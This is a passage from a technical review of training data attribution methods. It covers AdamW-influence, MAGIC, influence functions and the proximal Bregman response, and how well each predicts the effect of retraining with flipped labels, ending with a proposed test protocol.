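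The most important mismatch was in the optimiser. Earlier formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It sets the size of each step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. A changed example therefore affects later steps through the parameters and both averages. Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, tracks the effect on all three, which takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD formula.

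With AdamW, even a single step is not linear in the labels. At the first step, both averages contain only the current gradient, so the ratio is almost exactly +1 or −1. If Alice's five cars took their first step from zero with AdamW, correcting one or two labels would leave the step unchanged, and correcting three would reverse it. The derivative with respect to the labels would be close to zero before and after the reversal, so a linear prediction would miss the reversal. The effect is weaker at later steps because the averages contain many gradients.

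To test the formulas, Deng and colleagues left one example out of one training step, continued training with everything else unchanged, and measured the effect on the test loss. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Step size | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
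| | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The formula has to match the optimiser that produced the recorded run. The AdamW formula was better in every row, but when the digit network was trained with SGD and a step size of 0.001, the SGD formula reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047.

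Step size mattered even more for the digit network. Larger steps cause larger errors because they move the parameters farther from the values at which the formula measures the curvature. The error also depends on how many steps remain, since an early change affects more of them. Close to the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly at all three step sizes tested. A relabelled example usually appears in many passes through the data, so its predicted effect combines accurate late contributions with less accurate early ones.

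The digit network trained for only 78 steps, and the GPT-2 and Llama runs in the table for only 48 and 64. With AdamW and a step size of 0.00001, 78 steps move each parameter by about 0.0008 at most, so the correlation of 0.786 was probably measured on a network that had hardly begun to learn. With a step size of 0.001, a common choice for AdamW, the correlation was only 0.205, even though the change affected only one step.

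Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but some may come from their implementation, which replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the examples' gradients. That matrix cannot represent negative curvature, so it misses directions in which the two runs separate. Their analysis did not include MAGIC, which uses exact derivatives.

They also derived a way to estimate the error without retraining. For each parameter, the error that a step adds is roughly proportional to

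α (‖d‖² / √v + h² / v)

Here d is the predicted parameter change before that step, h is the resulting change in this parameter's gradient, and v is AdamW's average squared gradient. The first term is the squared gap from the general argument. The second term arises because AdamW divides by a quantity that also depends on the gradient. Adding up the steps gives a score for each training example, assuming for simplicity that later steps neither shrink nor magnify the errors.

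Deng and colleagues compared this score with the actual error for all 4,992 training examples, using two networks and two step sizes. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89. The score can therefore identify the least reliable predictions, but it can't provide error bars because the formula gives only relative sizes. The same calculation should work for label flips if d is the predicted effect of the whole set of flips. Doubling d would quadruple both terms, so the score would at least indicate that predictions for large sets are less reliable.

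Looking further ahead includes more of an example's effects, but the added error eventually outweighs this benefit. Deng and colleagues used AdamW-influence during training to choose the examples expected to help most after K more steps. On handwritten digits, the best of four values of K was 5 with a step size of 0.01, 10 with 0.001 and 25 with 0.0001.

### Short windows in a long training run

Lee and colleagues trained small language models, with 86 and 152 million parameters, on web text and arithmetic. Their results show how far the exact derivative can reach in practice. The arithmetic included four kinds of material, among them worked examples and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, while the test used the opposite order, which the models had never seen. The larger model eventually solved all 200 test problems.

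MAGIC's calculation failed on the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the influence scores were not finite numbers. The calculation moves backwards through the run, and the sensitivity of the test loss to the parameters grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step back. At that rate, a value that starts at 1 would exceed the limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 3 × 10³⁸, after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps.

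Lee and colleagues then limited the size of this sensitivity at each step, which made all the scores finite but left the LDS at about 0.2. With only 12 retraining runs for each of two random seeds, that is not clearly different from chance. This repair failed, but limiting the sensitivity also meant that the scores were no longer exact derivatives, so the experiment does not show how well the exact derivatives would have predicted the results.

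They had more success with short windows. In each window, they continued training from a saved checkpoint and predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data used in those steps. For the larger model, they tested four windows of 100 steps, with 48 retraining runs in each.

| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

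The lowest value came from the window in which the ability was just appearing. In the smaller model, the LDS fell as the windows got longer. With 256 text sequences per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400 steps. Batch size mattered too, with an LDS of only 0.08 for 64 sequences per step and 0.97 to 0.99 for 512. But the windows with 512 sequences were only 25 steps long, so these results don't fully separate the effects of batch size and window length. The limit of a few hundred steps is specific to this setup.

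A prediction over a window of training starts from parameters that earlier training produced with the old labels. It therefore estimates the effect of correcting the labels from that checkpoint onwards, while most people who change labels would want to know the effect of correcting them from the start. If a systematic labelling error had already shaped the model by that checkpoint, the prediction leaves out most of the error's effect.

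The rankings also depended on the run. Lee and colleagues compared windows that used the same data but differed in batch size, optimiser or a numerical setting. Between windows, the rankings of individual blocks of text had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were usually overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

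These patterns partly matched the effects of much larger changes. Lee and colleagues removed one kind of arithmetic material at a time and trained for eight passes through the remaining data. The model solved none of the test problems without worked examples and 126 without isolated facts, compared with an average of 148 after random removal. Across the four kinds, the more overrepresented a kind was in the short window, the more damage its removal did. With only four kinds, this order would match by chance one time in 24. The result is still encouraging for systematic label errors, which also affect a whole category of examples, although removing text differs from relabelling it.

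### Training has to respond smoothly

A derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same over the change it is meant to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom make this a condition of their method in *MAGIC*, where they call training smooth if a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only a little. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double its effect. If the effect varies erratically instead, even an exact derivative is accurate only very close to the recorded run.

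Many standard training programs are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that, for such programs, no method can predict retraining well by adding up the effects of separate examples. One can often find a similar program that is smooth, but this can take work.

AdamW's update, for example, contains √v, whose slope is 1/(2√v) and grows without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 10⁻¹², the slope is 500,000. Adding a small constant under the root limits the slope, and a constant of 10⁻⁶ keeps it below 500. In Lee and colleagues' smaller model, the scores were not finite without the constant, while 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96. With constants of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model no longer learned the arithmetic, so making training more predictable can also make it less effective.

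Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. In their experience, this was enough to make training smooth, but the method then ignores the influence of the data in those first steps. For label flips, it would predict the result of a second run that trained on the old labels during those steps and the new ones afterwards.

Smoothness is easy to check for a particular set of flips. With labels of 0 and 1, someone could retrain once with each of these labels moved 5% of the way to its new value, and once with each moved 10%. If the second run doesn't change the test score by about twice as much as the first, the derivative is unlikely to predict the full flip. Passing this test doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, because a full flip moves the labels ten times as far as the second run does. In the intercept example,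 a small fractional change passes easily, but the prediction for 41 flips is still far off.

### A single changed weight can lead to another minimum

The first steps are a problem because neural networks are extremely sensitive to small changes early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network, copied it at some point, changed the copy slightly, and continued training both with the same batches and random choices. Any difference at the end therefore came from that change.

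The final networks were compared by measuring the training loss along a straight line from one set of parameters to the other. If the loss rises above the values expected from the two endpoints, a barrier separates them, and the runs ended in different minima. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks did not remove the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their neurons.

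This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of the training steps. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. This decline in sensitivity may be why a few hundred preliminary steps can make training smooth enough for MAGIC.

Label flips can easily fall within the sensitive period. In a run with 100 passes through the data, the first 0.5% of training covers half a pass, so about half of the relabelled examples would already have appeared. Each would change the gradients of many weights. The second run may then approach a different minimum from the recorded run's, whose curvature the prediction uses. Different minima can still produce the same decision for a given input, but the recorded run provides little information about which decision the new minimum would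 produce.

Kwok and colleagues found that raising the step size more gradually at the start, using larger batches, and making the network wider and shallower all reduced the sensitivity. Adam and a penalty on large weights increased it. Combining the wider network with the more gradual rise in step size reduced it further, but did not remove the barriers for changes made at the very beginning.

Fine-tuning is usually safer because it starts from a trained network. In the image experiments, networks trained for longer beforehand were more stable. But on two language tasks, BERT was least stable when fine-tuning started from its final checkpoint, after two million steps. The reliability of a prediction for changed fine-tuning labels may therefore depend on the starting checkpoint as well as on the labels.

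Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the runs did not grow exponentially. This seems to contradict Schioppa and colleagues, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Kwok and colleagues changed the parameters once, while Schioppa and colleagues changed the loss at every step and measured the distance against the sum of the step sizes. A label flip is more like the second experiment because it affects training each time the example appears. Neither study measured how quickly a relabelled run moves away from the recorded one, although this would take only one more training run with the same batches and random choices.

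## Comparing predictions with actual retraining

The obvious way to test a prediction is to change the labels, retrain and compare the scores. But the second run can differ from the recorded one in more than its labels, and each way of setting it up measures a different effect. In the two-step run with five mislabelled cars, correcting a single label can give four answers:

| Second run | Test car's score | Change from the recorded 2.88 |
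|---|---|---|
| Same starting point, new label in both steps | 1.41 | −1.47 |
| Starting point 1 instead of 0, new label in both steps | 1.38 | −1.50 |
| Two more steps from the trained parameters, with the new label | 1.67 | −1.21 |
| New label in the last step only | 1.88 | −1.00 |

The changes in the second and third rows include effects other than the label's. In the second row, starting from 1 with the old labels gives 2.78, so the label accounts for only −1.40 of the change. In the third row, two more steps with the old labels would have raised the score to 3.35, so the effect of the label is −1.68.

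### Which second run each method predicts

Most training programs generate their random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, from a number called the seed. Retraining with the same seed isolates the effect of the changed labels on one run. But a developer who corrects labels and retrains the model may well use a different seed.

| Method | Second run it predicts | What it needs | Computation for one test input | Main assumption |
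|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step approximation | New labels in the final update only | Final parameters, last step size and batch | One dot product per label | For full retraining: earlier updates would not change |
| Additive approximation | Same seed and order, new labels throughout | Checkpoints and step sizes | Gradients at each checkpoint | Early changes do not alter later updates |
| Unrolled differentiation | Same seed and order, new labels throughout | Every step, or a run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five training runs with MAGIC | The recorded curvature still holds |
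| Influence function | Continuing from the trained parameters to a new minimum | Final parameters and training data | Thousands of Hessian-vector products, then one dot product per label | Training has converged and the Hessian has an inverse |

None of these methods can predict a run with a fresh seed from one recorded run. Averaging the predictions from several recorded runs can estimate the average effect.

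In logistic regression, the last-step formula also gives the exact effect of new labels on one further step of the same size. To measure that effect, one would take the step from the trained parameters once with each set of labels and compare the scores. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a longer version of this experiment for people who have only the finished model, such as one they downloaded. The method is to continue training with and without an example, take the difference to remove the effect of the extra training, and average over many random orders of the data.

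Wei and colleagues show that a first-order approximation of this experiment gives the dot product of the training and test gradients, while a second-order approximation gives the influence function. They tested both on tabular data, photographs and film reviews, averaging over 100 random orders. The dot product matched the experiment best after a little further training, then became less accurate. On tabular data, most influence function methods stayed about as accurate or improved, but never matched the experiment as well as the dot product at its best. All the methods did much worse on photographs and film reviews.

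### Five gaps between influence functions and retraining

An earlier paper by the lead author of SOURCE examines why influence functions so often disagree with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, turned retraining into the influence function by making five changes, one after another, and measured how much each changed the network's outputs:

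1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the original starting point (warm-start gap).
2. Add a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters, which corresponds to the term that makes the Hessian invertible (proximity gap).
3. Replace the training labels with the network's own predictions, so that the trained parameters are already optimal (non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network and the loss with local approximations (linearisation error).
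5. Compute the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately (solver error).

They removed 20 random training examples from each dataset, one at a time. To retrain from the start, they used the original starting parameters and kept the same order of batches for the length of the original run. They then continued for half as long again, to match the extra training in the other versions. The table gives the average distance between the outputs on the training data before and after each change. The scale differs between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

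| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, clothing photographs | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

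In the neural networks, most of the disagreement comes from the first three changes, which alter the experiment that the influence function approximates. After these changes, removing example z from N training examples means minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ̂)) − (1/N) ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ denotes the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged. D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. With the usual classification loss, minimising D amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities as labels. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

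Influence functions predicted the results of the proximal objective much better than they predicted the results of retraining. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal objective, −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from the start, and −0.28 to 0.51 with continued training. With only 20 removals per network, correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction can easily arise by chance.

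These experiments removed single examples, and relabelling can give a very different result. For a label flip, the proximal objective again uses the predicted probabilities as labels, but shifts the flipped example's label by 1. If the classifier gives a car a 98% probability of being an animal, correcting the car's label from 1 to 0 changes its label in the proximal objective from 0.98 to −0.02.

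In the 100-step run with five cars, the recorded score is 6.24. Without the distance penalty, the two calculations give these scores:

| Change to one car | Influence function | Proximal objective |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 6.04 | 6.02 |
| Relabel it as "vehicle" | −96.7 | 1.37 |

Retraining for 100 steps with one corrected label gives 1.39. The proximal objective is therefore nearly right, and almost all of the influence function's error comes from linearisation. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rose sharply when they removed more of the data.

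### Does it matter if a method misses retraining?

A person contesting a decision wants to know what the decision would have been if the classifier had been trained on other labels. This is a causal question, and a method that matches the proximal objective but not retraining doesn't answer it.

Bae and colleagues reply that retraining also measures irrelevant effects. Developers often stop training before it converges, so continuing without one example changes the network mainly because of the extra training. Bae and colleagues call this effect "simply a nuisance" and argue that when it causes influence functions and retraining to disagree, influence functions can be more useful.

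One of their own experiments supports this. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to the trained parameters. On four datasets, this raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92.

The reply works for extra training, but a second run with the same seed and number of steps avoids that problem without it. The reply also doesn't remove the warm-start gap, which matters to anyone asking what would have happened with different labels from the start.

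The evidence is stronger when the aim is only to find labels worth checking. In a test where 10% of the training digits had random labels, ranking examples by the proximal objective put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list. Influence functions also did much better than random checking.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check whether highly ranked examples are relevant. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test questions that only the model with the full data got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where a keyword search reached 100%. For facts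 it was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. Some, for example, mentioned only one of the two names in a fact.

### When the noise is larger than the effect

If each retraining run uses a new seed, the effect of changing one label can be much smaller than the variation between seeds. Suppose that relabelling an example lowers a score by 0.1 on average, while scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.05 would take 800 runs with the original label and 800 with the new one.

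Using the same seeds for both labels helps if the paired runs stay similar. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs are enough. If the label change leads the two runs to different minima, pairing may help little.

*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for large models, uses paired runs to measure the effect of removing single examples from a small GPT-2 model's training data. For each of 50 seeds, the experiment trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each lack one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. All runs within a seed share the same starting parameters and batches. The experiment averages the effects over the seeds.

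Noise also makes good methods look worse in tests that remove many examples at once. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compare the variance between runs on the same subset of the data with the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio ν of the first to the second was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on encyclopedia text and 0.19 for BERT on pairs of questions and sentences. If a test averages R runs per subset, then

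measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R)

On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single runs, and 0.77 with averages of five runs. This is one reason MAGIC's high scores, which Ilyas and Engstrom measured with all random choices fixed, cannot be compared directly with scores from tests that use fresh seeds.

More runs per subset reduce the noise, but estimating the noise and correcting the correlation for it takes less computation. Vary and colleagues found that two runs per subset were enough to make this correction. With it, they reproduced the usual five-run scores equally accurately, using between a fifth and half as many training runs.

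### Predicting a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats every training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and aims to predict how that distribution changes with the data. On this view, a correct method can still have a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining, because removing one example may change the distribution so little that it takes very many runs to see the difference.

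The distributional influence of a training example is the difference between the distributions of a model's output when it is trained with and without that example. This difference can be measured by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the mean most, while removing another shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

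The spread of scores across training runs also affects decisions. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of runs give a negative decision. If a label change doubles the standard deviation without moving the mean, the share rises to 31%.

To predict the distribution of outputs after retraining, one trains several models with different seeds, uses unrolled differentiation through each run to estimate how the data change would alter that model's output, and adds the estimate to the output. In a test with a small network that predicts concrete strength, the adjusted outputs were closer than the original ones to the outputs of retrained models.

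The paper's proof that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, mentioned earlier, does not assume that the loss is convex. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, but fast enough that the sum of their squares stays finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If training then converges to a local minimum, the recurrence for the effect of removing an example settles at

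H⁺ ∇ℓ

plus a part along directions in which the loss is flat. H⁺ inverts the Hessian only in the directions where the loss curves. The flat part depends on the history of the run and may never settle, but in the concrete test it hardly affected the predictions.

The proof does not require the loss to be convex, because it uses only the curvature around the minimum that each run reaches. It does require that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions, and that the non-zero curvatures at the possible minima not come arbitrarily close to zero. If training converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the estimated effect is expected to grow without limit.

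The theorem makes influence functions more credible for neural networks, but only as derivatives. Flipping a label can change which minimum a training run reaches, and influence functions miss this because they only shift each recorded model slightly within its own minimum.

### Proposing label changes and confirming them by retraining

Predictions don't have to be accurate if they are used only to choose which labels to change and the decision is then checked by retraining. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* tests this approach on seven datasets, for tasks such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. It averages the two rankings described earlier, one from linear regression and one from the network's activations.

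The search may change at most 0.1% of the training labels, or one label in the small datasets. It can change only labels that pass a filter, for example those of people in the same demographic group as the test person. In the four larger datasets, it makes up to ten attempts for each number of flips. The first attempt flips the highest-ranked labels, and the others flip labels picked at random from slightly further down the ranking. The table compares the number of decisions changed by this search with the numbers changed by flipping random labels and by flipping the labels of the training examples most similar to the test input.

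| Dataset | Training examples | Most flips allowed | Test cases | Combined ranking | Random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student | 389 | 1 | 121 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German | 600 | 1 | 182 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| Compas | 3,702 | 4 | 200 | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Default | 18,000 | 18 | 200 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank | 18,292 | 19 | 200 | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult | 27,132 | 28 | 200 | 44 | 15 | 15 |

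On the three small datasets, trying every permitted flip showed that 65 decisions could change. The search found 61 of them, the linear regression coefficients alone found 59, and the activation ranking alone found 50. A model that is exactly linear in the labels can therefore be a good guide to which labels matter in a small neural network.

In the larger datasets, only 15 of the 113 changed decisions came from the first attempt, which flipped a single label. The whole search took an average of 15 to 196 seconds per test case, including at most six seconds for ranking.

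The study gives no success rates for influence functions because they were too slow. On the Student dataset, the four versions tested took between just under one hour and 70 hours per test case. A training run on that dataset takes about 0.3 seconds. Flipping each of the 389 labels in turn and retraining would therefore take about two minutes, so there is little reason to predict the effect of single flips for models this small.

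All the runs use fixed seeds, so a changed decision in a run results from the changed labels. But the same decision may not change with another seed, especially if the original score was close to zero. The programs also stop training according to the validation loss, so flipping labels can change the length of the run. Anyone using a changed decision as evidence of unfair labels should repeat both the original and the relabelled run with several seeds.

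### A test protocol for label flips

A direct test of the linear prediction could work as follows:

1. Record a run with a fixed seed, order of data, step sizes and number of steps. Repeat it with the original labels to check that it gives the same scores.
2. Choose test inputs with scores both near and far from zero. Before computing any predictions, choose some random sets of labels and some sets of related examples, such as all reviews containing a certain word. Test the method's own highest-ranked labels as a separate group.
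3. Let each set grow from 1 label to 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the labels already in it.
4. Predict all the new scores from the recorded run, then retrain from the start with the same seed for every set.
5. Repeat everything with at least one other seed, including the run with the original labels.

With 32 sets, six sizes and two seeds, this takes 384 relabelled runs. Training them all takes about six minutes for the networks in the fairness study, and roughly a day on one A100 chip for the CIFAR-10 classifier used to test MAGIC.

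The results should show accuracy on sign, rank and size separately, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. In the 100-step car example, the last-step approximation puts the scores for one to five corrected labels in the right order, but gets the decision right for only two of the five. It also predicts that the first correction lowers the score by 1, whereas retraining with that correction lowers it by 4.85.

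The most informative figures for judging predictions of the sign are the share of actual reversals that the method predicted and the share of its predicted reversals that happened. Overall accuracy can mislead because most decisions may not change. The search in the fairness study reversed only 174 of 1,113 decisions, so always predicting "no change" would usually be right on similar data.

Rank correlations should compare sets of the same size for the same test input. Otherwise a method can score well just by predicting that more flips have a larger effect, as in the car example. The ordinary rank correlation is also biased when there are few sets. Vary and colleagues corrected this bias and got as accurate a result from 32 subsets as from 96 without the correction.

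To show how accurately the size of changes is predicted, the report should give the ratio of predicted to actual change and the typical error in the predicted score for each number of flipped labels. It should also compare the predicted and actual number of flipped labels at which each decision reverses.
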